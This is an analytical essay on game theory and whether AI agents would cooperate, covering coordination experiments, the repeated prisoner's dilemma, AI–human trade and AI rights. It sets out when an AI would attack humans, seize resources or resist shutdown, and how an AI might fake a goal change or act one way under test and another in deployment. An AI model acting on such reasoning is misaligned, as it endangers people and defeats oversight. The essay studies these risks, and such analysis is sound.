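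This agent is exactly indifferent, so it might switch by chance and break the deadlock. In another case from Chen and colleagues, altruists have a positive reason to stay put. Suppose ten agents share a facility that costs 100, when they could all share one that costs 1. If one agent moves alone, the group has to pay for both facilities and the total rises to 101, so an altruist stays. A selfish agent moves at once because its own payment falls from 10 to 1, and the others soon follow. For fully altruistic agents in games like this, the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

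If every agent wants the lowest total, the best outcome is always an equilibrium, which is why the best equilibrium improves with altruism. But a group can get stuck in a worse equilibrium that it could leave only if several agents moved together. Altruists may even be slower to leave, because they count the disruption leaving would cause.

Very intelligent altruists would probably choose the cheap facility, because it is obviously better for all of them and each could expect the others to notice this. But they would need to trust that expectation, as well as share a goal and understand the costs. If several outcomes were equally good, they might have no way to know which one the others expected.

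Altruism does reliably help when every agent uses one resource and all choose from the same list, like jobs that each need one server. With linear costs, the price of anarchy is then $4/(3 + \alpha)$, which falls from 4/3 to 1 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. Whenever the total cost could be lower, a single agent can always lower it by switching resources, and an altruist in a position to make that switch will do so.

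This guarantee assumes that each agent settles on a definite choice. Suppose ten agents each pick one of ten servers at random, and a server's delay equals its number of users. The expected total delay is 19, but it would be 10 if each agent used a different server. No agent can lower the expected total by choosing a particular server, because it doesn't know where the others will go. Choosing at random is therefore an equilibrium, however altruistic the agents are.

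Language models have similar difficulty dividing up work. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents each had one job left to complete. Server A could process six jobs and server B could process two. Once copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 knew how server A could recover from a failure and saw evidence that it had, all nine chose it, so six jobs got done and server B stood idle. Each agent was trying only to complete its own job, and any one of them could have raised its chance of success from six in nine to certainty by choosing B. They had good evidence about the servers but no way to tell which agents should use which server.

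### Optimising against a world that reacts

The agents in an equilibrium model predict each other correctly. Trivedi and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that don't. Developers train and test these systems on past data, in which other people's behaviour is already fixed, and then release them among people who react. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach to design "solipsistic". They define several terms to describe what goes wrong:

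- **Endogenous non-stationarity:** using a system changes its environment or its rewards, because others adapt to it.
- **Train-test-deploy gap:** the system's performance on past data minus its performance in use.
- **Self-undermining property:** a change that improves the system's performance on past data makes it do worse in use.
- **Equilibrium selection risk:** the welfare lost when releasing a system pushes society from one equilibrium to a worse one.

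For example, suppose an AI buys supplies for a company and learns from old records that a shop takes $10 off each item in the evening. If it makes a share $\theta$ of its purchases in the evening, the records predict an average saving of $10\theta$ dollars. But the shop notices and cuts the discount to $10(1 - \theta)$, so the real saving is

$$10\,\theta\,(1 - \theta)$$

This rises until half the purchases happen in the evening and then falls. An AI that trusts the records will buy everything in the evening and save nothing, because its strategy undermines itself past the halfway point.

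Trivedi and colleagues prove that this happens when others respond smoothly to the system in ways that harm it, the system relies on patterns that hold only while others stay the same, and the responses are strong enough to outweigh the direct gain. They argue that greater capability can make matters worse because a more capable system gives others a stronger reason to adapt. But the proof assumes strong responses and doesn't derive them from capability. A more capable buyer might also work out how the shop will respond and stop at half to save money, without caring about the shop.

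They reply that other agents' reactions pose a different kind of prediction problem, because a powerful new system creates situations that have never existed before, people change their behaviour when they learn of a forecast, and there are too many possible combinations of reactions to model. Financial markets remain hard to predict after decades of increasingly sophisticated modelling, partly because traders act on the predictions. These are good reasons to doubt that any agent could foresee everything, but they don't show that a more intelligent agent would usually do worse than a less intelligent one. Perfect foresight also wouldn't help Pigou's drivers, who already predict each other correctly.

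Trivedi and colleagues also argue that even an AI with perfect foresight should not impose its solutions, because people in an open society are entitled to challenge decisions that affect them. This gives a society a reason to refuse such an AI, but it gives the AI a reason to hold back only if the AI cares about legitimacy or people can stop it.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which a forecast made traffic worse. Fifty copies of a small GPT model chose repeatedly between two identical roads. When the agents received a daily tip naming the less crowded road, the average journey took 64 minutes. When the researchers added a warning that many drivers would probably follow the tip, about 96 per cent of the agents took the other road to avoid a rush that did not happen, and the average rose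 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Groups of 20 people who received the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

The agents predicted how others would react to the tip but failed to consider that the others had read the warning too. More intelligence might correct this. When the researchers let the same model reason before it answered, it no longer stuck to one road.

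*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) supports the claim about capability more directly, though its evidence is weak. Seven small language models repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource that could serve only some of them. When the resource had room for fewer than about half of them, a population of different models that learned from experience overloaded it more often than the simplest population did, but when there was room for more, the learning population hardly ever overloaded it. However, Johnson set each agent in the simplest population to try the resource with a probability equal to the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents. The other agents did not know the capacity, so the simplest population had an advantage that had little to do with being less intelligent.

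### Closing the gap

The most direct remedy is central control. A planner who wanted to minimize total travel time and could direct every car would send half of Pigou's drivers along each road. A planner who controls only some cars can also help on simple networks, but Brown cites negative results for complex ones.

A toll can achieve the same split without anyone directing the cars. The right toll on each road equals the delay that one more driver causes to others, which is $x\,\ell'(x)$. At the best split, the toll on the short road is worth half an hour of a driver's time. Travel time and toll then add up to the equivalent of an hour on either road, so selfish drivers divide evenly. Average travel time falls by a quarter of an hour, but the average toll is worth exactly that much, so drivers benefit only if whoever collects the money gives it back or spends it on them. If some drivers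 ignore tolls, charging the rest can make traffic considerably worse than having no toll, for the same reason that a mixture of altruists and selfish drivers can.

The drivers could also make a binding agreement to take the short road on alternate days. Each would then travel for 45 minutes on average, so every selfish driver has a reason to sign. The agreement has to be binding because a driver assigned to the wide road can still save half an hour by taking the short one. If the drivers expect to meet again, the threat of losing the others' cooperation may be enough to enforce it. Tolls and agreements change which choice is in each driver's interest, and drivers can support both without caring any more about each other. Trivedi and colleagues likewise want developers to design institutions for AI agents, such as rules for bidding and reputation, that make cooperation worthwhile for each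 agent.

Agents that share a goal may need only a chance to plan together. The ten altruists could agree to move to the cheap facility at the same time, and none would want to break the agreement. Joint planning can even be enough for selfish agents when the best outcome is an equilibrium. In the server experiment, seven agents could have gone to A and two to B, which would have completed eight jobs. An agent at A would then have had a six-in-seven chance of success, against two in three if it moved to B, so it would have had no reason to switch. The agents needed only a way to decide which two should go to B. When Ezaki and his co-authors gave each agent a different number, without explaining its purpose, copies of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite spread across the servers and completed more jobs.

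## When is cooperation the best policy for almost any goal?

Selfish agents who deal with each other repeatedly may not need tolls or binding contracts to cooperate, because each can reward cooperation and punish defection. On this basis, the strongest instrumental form of the interdependence argument is that an agent will get more of whatever it wants with partners than with enemies, so a good planner will cooperate. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* argues that a system able to foresee all the effects of defecting, including damage to the institutions and information it relied on, would have strong instrumental reasons not to defect.

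### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose Ann and Bob play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. In each round, a player gets $T$ (the "temptation", 5 in the earlier table) for defecting while the other cooperates, $R$ (the "reward", 3) if both cooperate and $P$ (the "punishment", 1) if both defect. Ann gives each round $\delta$ times as much weight as the one before. If she cares equally about every round but the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one, $\delta$ is 0.8, and it is lower if she is also impatient.

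Bob cooperates until Ann defects, and from then on he always defects. If Ann always cooperates, her payoffs add up to

$$R + \delta R + \delta^2 R + \dots = \frac{R}{1-\delta}$$

If she defects now, she gets $T$ once and $P$ in every later round:

$$T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}$$

The first total is at least as large as the second when $R \ge (1-\delta)T + \delta P$, which we can rearrange as

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

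For payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.8, Ann gets 15 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. At 0.3 she gets about 4.3 by cooperating and 5.4 by defecting, so she defects.

The payoffs could be paperclips, money or lives saved, so the result applies to a wide range of final goals. But some goals give the future little weight. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible by Friday doesn't care what its partners do after that. And if both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first.

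Whether Ann should cooperate also depends on how well she does without cooperation. If she could get 2.5 a round when Bob refused to cooperate, she would need a weight of at least 0.8. If she could get 3, she would have no reason to cooperate, however much she cared about the future. So the better an agent can do alone, the more patient it must be for cooperation to be worthwhile.

### Bad equilibria survive too

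The folk theorem shows that repeating a game does little to narrow down its possible outcomes. If the players are patient enough, almost any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce is possible in some equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose Bob announces that he will cooperate only in every other round, while Ann must cooperate in every round. If either departs from this pattern, both will defect forever. Ann then averages 1.5 a round and Bob averages 4. At a weight of 0.9, Ann does better by keeping to the pattern than by breaking it, so the pattern is an equilibrium. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate.

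A more intelligent Ann could list all these possibilities, but she would still have to deal with whatever Bob expected. A more intelligent Bob might see that he could get 4 instead of 3. Even when some form of cooperation is the best policy for both, its terms may produce far less than the highest possible total welfare.

### Cooperation on a network

Cooperation can also spread among agents that plan nothing. Hisashi Ohtsuki and co-authors (2006), in *A Simple Rule for the Evolution of Cooperation on Graphs and Social Networks*, studied a population in which each member interacts only with its neighbours. A cooperator pays a cost $c$ for each neighbour and gives each of them a benefit $b$, while a defector pays and gives nothing. From time to time a random member dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the gap with a copy of themselves. Those with higher payoffs are more likely to succeed.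 Natural selection then favours cooperation if

$$\frac{b}{c} > k$$

where $k$ is the average number of neighbours. If helping costs 1 and is worth 5 to the recipient, selection favours cooperators when each member has four neighbours, but not when each has six. Cooperators do well because their copies settle next to them, so much of their help goes to other cooperators. With more neighbours, more of it leaks to defectors.

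The rule assumes a large population in which each member has few neighbours and payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. It is exact for networks where every member has the same number of neighbours and approximate for others. The rule also depends on how members replace each other. If a successful member reproduces first and its copy then displaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation in this model.

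Ohtsuki's rule describes which agents are likely to exist, not what a clever agent would choose. It also goes against the idea that denser connections favour cooperation, since adding links raises the threshold for cooperation. *Attractor Basins* calls cooperation the stable outcome in complex adaptive systems and compares the paperclip maximiser to a cancer cell that has stopped working for the body. But under Ohtsuki's rule, whether cooperation is stable depends on its costs, the number of links and how agents are replaced. Cancer is also an awkward example for the paper's claim, since tumours often kill their hosts.

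### Trade instead of war

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the best recent case that AIs with goals unlike ours would still have reason to keep the peace. By default, they argue, an AI company will want to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI will want to prevent this. Each side does best by striking first, as in the prisoner's dilemma. They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue.

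A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small exchanges, such as computing time for a new vaccine, and whoever attacks gives up all the exchanges still to come. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade brings each side 3 units. After $n$ trades, the payoffs are as follows, with the humans' payoff first:

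| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans trade | 0, 5,000 | $3n$, $3n$ |

After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade counts for $\delta$ times as much as the one before, the total can never exceed $3/(1-\delta)$, so no number of trades is enough unless $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, each side would have to give next year about 80 per cent as much weight as this year, and with one a week, about 97 per cent. Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements, which would make the condition much easier to meet.

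Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack is still an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too, but they think the much larger rewards of peace would lead both sides to trade. Trade needs to be a good deal more profitable than attack before it is safe to rely on. If trade would bring each side 5,001, a side should attack unless it puts the chance of being attacked below about 0.1 per cent. If trade would bring 6,000, it can tolerate a 50 per cent chance, and at 10,000, an 83 per cent chance.

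### Comparative advantage

All this assumes that humans have something to sell. Even if AIs become better than us at everything, David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that trade can still benefit both sides. In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules instead of the 20,000 needed to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules instead of the 20 needed to make the video.

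The AI has saved 10 joules. If it had taken the person's 10,000 joules, it could have made 500 videos. Comparative advantage makes trading better than leaving each other alone, but it doesn't make trading better than robbery.

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, objects that a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily spare Earth's sunlight just because it would lose little by doing so. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but $77 is a similarly small share of Bernard Arnault's wealth, and he won't necessarily give that to a stranger. He would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Yudkowsky argues that humans are likewise unlikely to produce more of what a superintelligence values from Earth's sunlight than it could produce itself. Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that everyone's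 labour continues to exist, but people sent horses to the glue factory when their work became worth less than the hay they ate.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees that trade won't protect us but gives a different reason. Ricardo's traders own themselves and can refuse any deal that would leave them worse off than being left alone, which horses could never do. A conqueror who could force people to work might keep them alive and take everything they made, so being productive wouldn't guarantee them a fair price for their work.

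Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, replies that humans are unlike horses. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at every job, whereas AIs will probably be far better than humans at some tasks and only slightly better at others, which leaves humans room to specialise. Humans can also use new technology, unlike horses, which couldn't drive tractors. Tabarrok adds that humans will own the AIs and spend some of the profits on things humans make. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that wages will collapse in a market economy, but it assumes that the AIs respect human property.

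Salib and Goldstein think the answer depends on which resource the AI is short of. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers and has too few computer chips. Humans don't need chips to live, so the AI might hire them to maintain its servers and save its chips for mathematics. More capable AIs would have better uses for their chips, so they would gain more from hiring people. But if the AI is short of energy, which people also need, they accept that its incentive would be to seize the power supply and let humans starve. An AI that is short of chips can also build more chip factories, which need energy and land, so it too could end up competing with humans for resources they need to live.

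### When patience favours attack

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes a formal model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which an agent decides what to do with different regions of the universe. Their agents trade only while trade gains them more than force would. A powerful agent has an incentive to rebuild the places where humans live, unless it values the state of those places for its own sake.

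A simple formula shows how this differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let $g$ be what an agent gets each year from its partner, $h$ what it would get each year from whatever it put in the partner's place, and $A$ the one-off gain from attacking, after subtracting the cost of the fight. Keeping the partner is better when

$$\frac{g-h}{1-\delta} > A$$

Suppose the partner brings in 10 a year, a replacement would bring in 8, and attacking would gain 30 at once. If the agent values each year at 0.9 times the year before, keeping the partner is worth 20 more than replacing it, so the agent attacks. At 0.95, keeping the partner is worth 40 more, so a more patient agent doesn't attack.

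Now suppose better machines bring in 11 a year, and the agent would lose 8 more in a fight than it could seize, so $A$ is −8. At a weight of 0.8, the agent would lose 5 by keeping its partner, which is less than 8, so it cooperates. At 0.9 it would lose 10, so it attacks. Once a replacement is better than the partner, caring more about the future gives an agent more reason to attack.

The agent might also lose the fight. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, points out that an AI with a poor chance of winning has less reason to attack. If peace is worth 60 to it, victory 100 and defeat nothing, it will attack only if its chance of winning is above 60 per cent. So making an AI less likely to win can prevent an attack, as long as the AI values peace more than defeat.

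### Why rational agents might still fight

Agents may fail to reach a peaceful deal even when one would make them all better off. Suppose Ann and Bob dispute a prize of 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. If each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each of them more than 40. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) build on the political scientist James Fearon's work and describe four main reasons rational agents might fight anyway.

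The first is private information. Suppose Ann doesn't know whether Bob is strong, with a 75 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 25 per cent chance, and thinks the two are equally likely. A strong Bob expects 60 from war and a weak one expects 20. If Ann offers 60, Bob will accept either way, and she keeps 40. If she offers 20, a weak Bob accepts and she keeps 80, but a strong Bob fights and she expects 20 from the war. On average the low offer brings her 50, so she makes it and ends up at war half the time. A strong Bob could tell Ann that he is strong, but a weak Bob could say the same, and proving his strength might reveal secrets that Ann could use against him.

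The second is that one side may be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose Ann and Bob will divide the prize next year, when Bob will be stronger and Ann's chance of winning a war will have fallen from 50 per cent to 10. She expects 40 from a war now but only 8 from a war next year. Bob would promise her 45 to avoid a war now, but once he is stronger he will have no reason to keep his word. Ann may therefore attack at once, even though she knows everything about him and both would prefer the promised deal.

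Miscoordination can also cause a war. If Ann and Bob each commit to fight unless they get 60 units, before learning what the other has done, they can't both get 60, so they fight. Some goals also make conflict more attractive. A spiteful agent counts the other side's losses as gains, and an agent with an all-or-nothing goal may prefer to gamble. If Ann's project is worthless unless she gets at least 70 units, she will prefer an even chance of winning 80 to a guaranteed 50. So even among agents of equal strength, peace is not the best policy for some goals.

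Advanced AIs might be better than humans at avoiding the first two problems. They could let rivals inspect copies of them, or jointly build a successor that would carry out their agreement. But Clifton and colleagues point out that AIs might become able to start a destructive war before they gain these skills, and that an AI that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. Very complex agents might be impossible to check. Being able to make more credible commitments could also do harm, because it makes threats more credible too, and it doesn't prevent two agents from committing to incompatible demands.

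*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that problems with information and commitment are especially likely between humans and AIs. Humans find it hard to measure what an AI can do or understand how it works, and the balance of power could shift quickly.

### Using a network against its members

An agent that studies how others depend on a network may also learn how to coerce them. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) observe that many global networks route most of their traffic through a few hubs. A state that controls a hub can spy on the traffic through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect.

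SWIFT is a Belgian organisation that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist funding. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Suppose a hub serves 50 banks equally. If it cuts one off, it loses 2 per cent of its business, while the bank loses all its connections. Anyone who maps the network accurately will see that only the bank is in danger, even though both sides depend on the network.

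Coercion encourages its victims to build a route around the hub, so a far-sighted hub might use its power sparingly. That restraint would still fall short of putting the good of the network first.

The outbreak of war in 1914 tested the hope that mutual dependence makes war irrational, because the states that fought were the most economically connected in the world. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell had argued that conquest no longer paid, because modern wealth rested on trade and credit that an invader would destroy. He reasoned that if a German army looted the Bank of England, the resulting panic would ruin German businesses too.

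Angell said that war had become futile, though people often misremember him as saying it had become impossible. He worried that statesmen hadn't noticed. The First World War was ruinous for winners as well as losers, so he was largely right about the damage war would do. A defender of the interdependence argument could add that wiser leaders would have stayed at peace.

But another explanation doesn't require the leaders to have been confused about trade. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of preventive war, in which a state attacks because it expects a rival to become stronger. German leaders feared that Russia would soon be too powerful to beat, much as Ann feared Bob. Conquest isn't always futile, either. The political scientist Peter Liberman showed in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers could extract a great deal from industrial economies,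 as Nazi Germany did from France.

Later evidence is more favourable to Angell. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Trade seems to make war less likely, at least between groups who cannot easily do without each other.

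### A paperclip maximiser that restrains itself

The economist Joshua Gans suggests that an AI might avoid seeking power because it fears its own creations. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2017) starts with a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones without any loss to themselves. If a paperclip maximiser is the strongest agent and can always use more resources, it takes everything. If it starts weak but can use resources to become stronger, it will still take everything as long as each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses.

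Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and it can gain power only by switching on one that specialises in gaining power. Such a specialist would become stronger than the paperclip maximiser and take its resources. The maximiser foresees that it would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It will use an AI that specialises in research, because that AI lacks the power to take its resources, and the maximiser gets its materials by trading.

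If humans can't control an AI with different goals, a paperclip maximiser may not be able to either. But this result depends on the two assumptions. If the maximiser can make itself stronger without changing its goal, or build a specialist that shares its goal, it has no such reason to hold back. Gans recognises this and leaves open whether an AI could do either.

The fear of disloyalty also has to be strong to deter the maximiser. Suppose it can make 100 paperclips by trading, 1,000 with a loyal specialist and none with a disloyal one. It will take the risk if it thinks the chance of loyalty is above 10 per cent. Peaceful trade would also require something like property law, because any human in Gans's jungle could rob a powerless AI.

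### The conditions for cooperation

An agent with almost any goal has good reason to cooperate when the following conditions hold together:

- **Continued interaction.** The agent expects to deal with its partners for a long time, has no known last round, and has a goal that gives the future enough weight.
- **Power to reward or punish.** The partners can make the agent noticeably better off if it cooperates and worse off if it doesn't.
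- **Costly replacement.** The agent would lose more by removing its partners than it would gain from their resources and from whatever replaced them.
- **Observable conduct.** The partners can tell when the agent has defected. If Bob notices only a fraction $q$ of Ann's defections, the weight she must give the next round rises from 0.5 to $1/(1+q)$. If she can hide nine out of ten, it is about 0.91.
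- **Credible commitment.** Each side can make promises that the other has reason to believe, especially when the balance of power is about to shift.

Some of these conditions can make up for the absence of others. A court that reliably enforces contracts can get strangers to cooperate even if they will never meet again, while long-time trading partners may cooperate without one.

Greater intelligence can make some of the five conditions more likely to hold and others less likely. It can help an agent foresee retaliation and design agreements that others can check. But it can also help the agent hide its actions, protect itself from punishment and build cheaper replacements for its partners. An AI that does all three could lose any reason to cooperate even though its goals hadn't changed.

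## Can dependence on others give an agent reason to change its final goal?

An agent may miss a profitable deal because nobody believes it will keep its word. Suppose Alice can lend a paperclip maximiser enough wire for 100 paperclips, and wants the value of 30 back. Once it has the wire, it will make more paperclips by keeping all of it, and no court or future deal gives it a reason to repay. Alice foresees this and lends nothing. The maximiser could solve the problem by changing what it wants. If it comes to care more about keeping promises than about 30 paperclips, and Alice can see this, she will lend the wire and it will make 70 paperclips instead of none.

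Miller and colleagues argue that dependence on others would often give AIs reason to rewrite their own utility functions. If they are right, this dependence can affect an agent's final goals as well as its means.

### Rewriting a goal to be trusted

An agent normally protects its goal because it judges any change by the goal it already has. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly selected desires give an agent some bias towards preserving them. But judging by its existing goal, the maximiser should change that goal for Alice, because it would get 70 paperclips instead of none. Keeping the old goal and merely planning to repay her wouldn't work as well, because Alice knows that as long as the maximiser wants only paperclips, it will keep the wire when the time comes.

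Miller and colleagues give three conditions for a change like this. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goal better, it must care how others will treat it, and they must be able to observe its goal, at least partly. It might show them its code, or let a trusted program read the code and report only the goal. Its actions would also reveal something about its goal. Once others know that an AI could make itself honest, they will be suspicious if it doesn't.

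The new goal does not have to be kind. An AI could make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers leave it alone, or make itself want to carry out threats, so that its own blackmail works. A paperclip maximiser that expected to meet enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, and the world would contain more paperclips.

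Complete honesty can be a disadvantage too. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong and destroy it if they know it is weak, in which case the AI loses 100. If they can't tell, they raid the fields, and the AI loses 20. An AI that everyone knows to be honest would announce that its castle was strong, so attackers would infer from its silence that the castle was weak, and it would lose 50 on average. A known liar would lose only 20, because attackers couldn't learn the castle's strength from what it said.

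Changing its goal can also lead an agent to outcomes that are bad by its original goal. Suppose a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each rewrites its goal to give the two products equal weight. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Fighting would result in 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would result in 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. These outcomes score 100 and 150 under their shared goal, so they give in, and the paperclip maker ends up wanting to get rid of paperclips. It could have prevented this by ruling out any later change that was unacceptable under its original goal, but its ally would then have trusted it less.

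Strong competition might leave even less of the original goals. Miller and colleagues imagine many AIs that meet in random pairs. The larger the share of its utility function an AI devotes to influencing others, for example by being a loyal ally, the more it earns. That share will approach 100 per cent if the AIs all have the same technology, can't agree to limit the competition, and die if they earn slightly less than their rivals. The survivors might end up with nearly the same utility function, though Miller and colleagues call this "merely a possibility". A mixture may survive instead, for instance if aggressive AIs do well among passive ones and badly among each other. Similar goals wouldn't guarantee harmony either, since two AIs that each want to survive will fight over the last of the fuel.

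### How much of an exception is it?

The January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, had a bolder title than its argument justified. The argument concerned only the strong form of the thesis, which holds that almost any goal is compatible with high intelligence in every environment. The published version added the word "Strong" to the title.

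The maximiser's final goal can change even if it adopts the new goal for the sake of paperclips, though a defender of the strong form might deny this. People can take up running to lose weight and end up running for its own sake. The test is how the maximiser behaves once Alice has handed over the wire, when repaying her would lose it 30 paperclips and gain it none. If it repays her anyway, it now has a final goal besides making paperclips. If it doesn't, it never made the change and Alice misjudged it.

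This is therefore a real exception to the strong form, but that form already fails wherever others can detect a goal and stop any agent that has it. The exception also doesn't favour the good of the whole. Which goal an agent adopts depends on whom it has to satisfy and how much they can see, so in a world run by thumbtack makers, it would come to value thumbtacks.

Greater intelligence may help an agent see the advantage of changing its goal, but may also help it fake the change. In the story that opens the paper, an AI considers pretending to care about humanity but decides against it because, at its current level of intelligence, humans would be too likely to catch it. A more intelligent AI in the same position might have pretended and kept its old goal.

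### Constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier had made a similar argument about people in *Morals by agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximiser does whatever is best for her, so she defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people she expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else. If everyone's disposition is visible and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while a straightforward maximiser gets 1 because nobody will cooperate with her. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to become a constrained maximiser, and therefore rational to act as one even when defecting would give a higher payoff.

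Gauthier claims only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can partly see their dispositions. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the population is constrained. Two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate with probability $p$, and otherwise both defect. A straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one with probability $q$. The average payoffs are then

$$\text{constrained: } 1 + 2pr - q(1-r) \qquad \text{straightforward: } 1 + 4qr$$

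Constrained maximisers do better when

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1+3r}{2r}$$

If half the population is constrained, $p$ must be more than 2.5 times $q$. If only a tenth is constrained, $p$ must be more than 6.5 times $q$, so the first few constrained maximisers need to be very good judges of character. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) reports that Gauthier calls it irrational not to develop this ability. In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) objects that the argument may work only for a single rational agent who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If everyone else is also choosing a disposition, she can't treat their dispositions as fixed.

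Parfit accepts that it could be rational to acquire a disposition like this, but denies that acting on the disposition must then be rational too. He imagines being stranded on a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to blow them both up unless Parfit obeys. Each can read the other's character, so Parfit makes himself into a person who ignores threats, which is his best hope of staying free. Then the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens him anyway and demands a coconut. Parfit refuses, and they both die. He thinks it was crazy to refuse, even though becoming someone who ignores threats was a reasonable gamble.

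MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, adds that a constrained maximiser's disposition is no longer useful to her once the other player has chosen. She should then drop it, by the same reasoning that led her to acquire it, and a partner who foresees this won't cooperate. MacIntosh proposes that she change her preferences. If she prefers to cooperate with people like herself, she does what she most wants by cooperating, and Parfit's complaint no longer applies.

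But she has to choose the new preferences carefully. Suppose both players come to value mutual cooperation at 40, defecting alone at 30, mutual defection at 20 and cooperating alone at 10. If each thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, both options are worth 25, and they have no reason to prefer one to the other. MacIntosh therefore proposes a preference for cooperating with those who have the same preference and defecting against everyone else, including people who always cooperate.

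### Programs that read each other's code

Computer programs can be more transparent than people. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which Ann and Bob each submit a program, and each program reads the other before choosing. One program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit CliqueBot, they get 3 each. If Ann instead submits a program that makes a different choice, its code must differ from CliqueBot's, so Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs, which makes the pair a "program equilibrium".

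CliqueBot is fragile, because a single extra space in the other program's code would make it defect. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, with each waiting for proof about the other. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why they cooperate:

1. Let $P$ be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot.
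2. If $P$ has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes $P$ true. FairBot's system of logic can prove this "if" statement.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true" can also prove $P$.
4. So $P$ has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

This version of FairBot may need unlimited time to search for a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends Löb's theorem to programs with limited resources. One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof, below a certain length, that the other program will cooperate, so no other program can exploit it. Another, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when the two play each other with the same limit on proof length, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

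Ann and Bob can use these programs without caring about each other. An agent with readable code might therefore get the benefits that Miller and colleagues describe without changing its final goal. The paperclip maximiser could show Alice code that would automatically return her share of the wire. It would need to change its goal only if it couldn't bind itself in a simpler way, perhaps because it would later be clever enough to get around any fixed rule.

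Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if players can always swap their program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which here means mutual defection. For example, if Bob learns about Ann's program only by testing it, the program can cooperate in the tests and defect whenever it can detect that the game is real.

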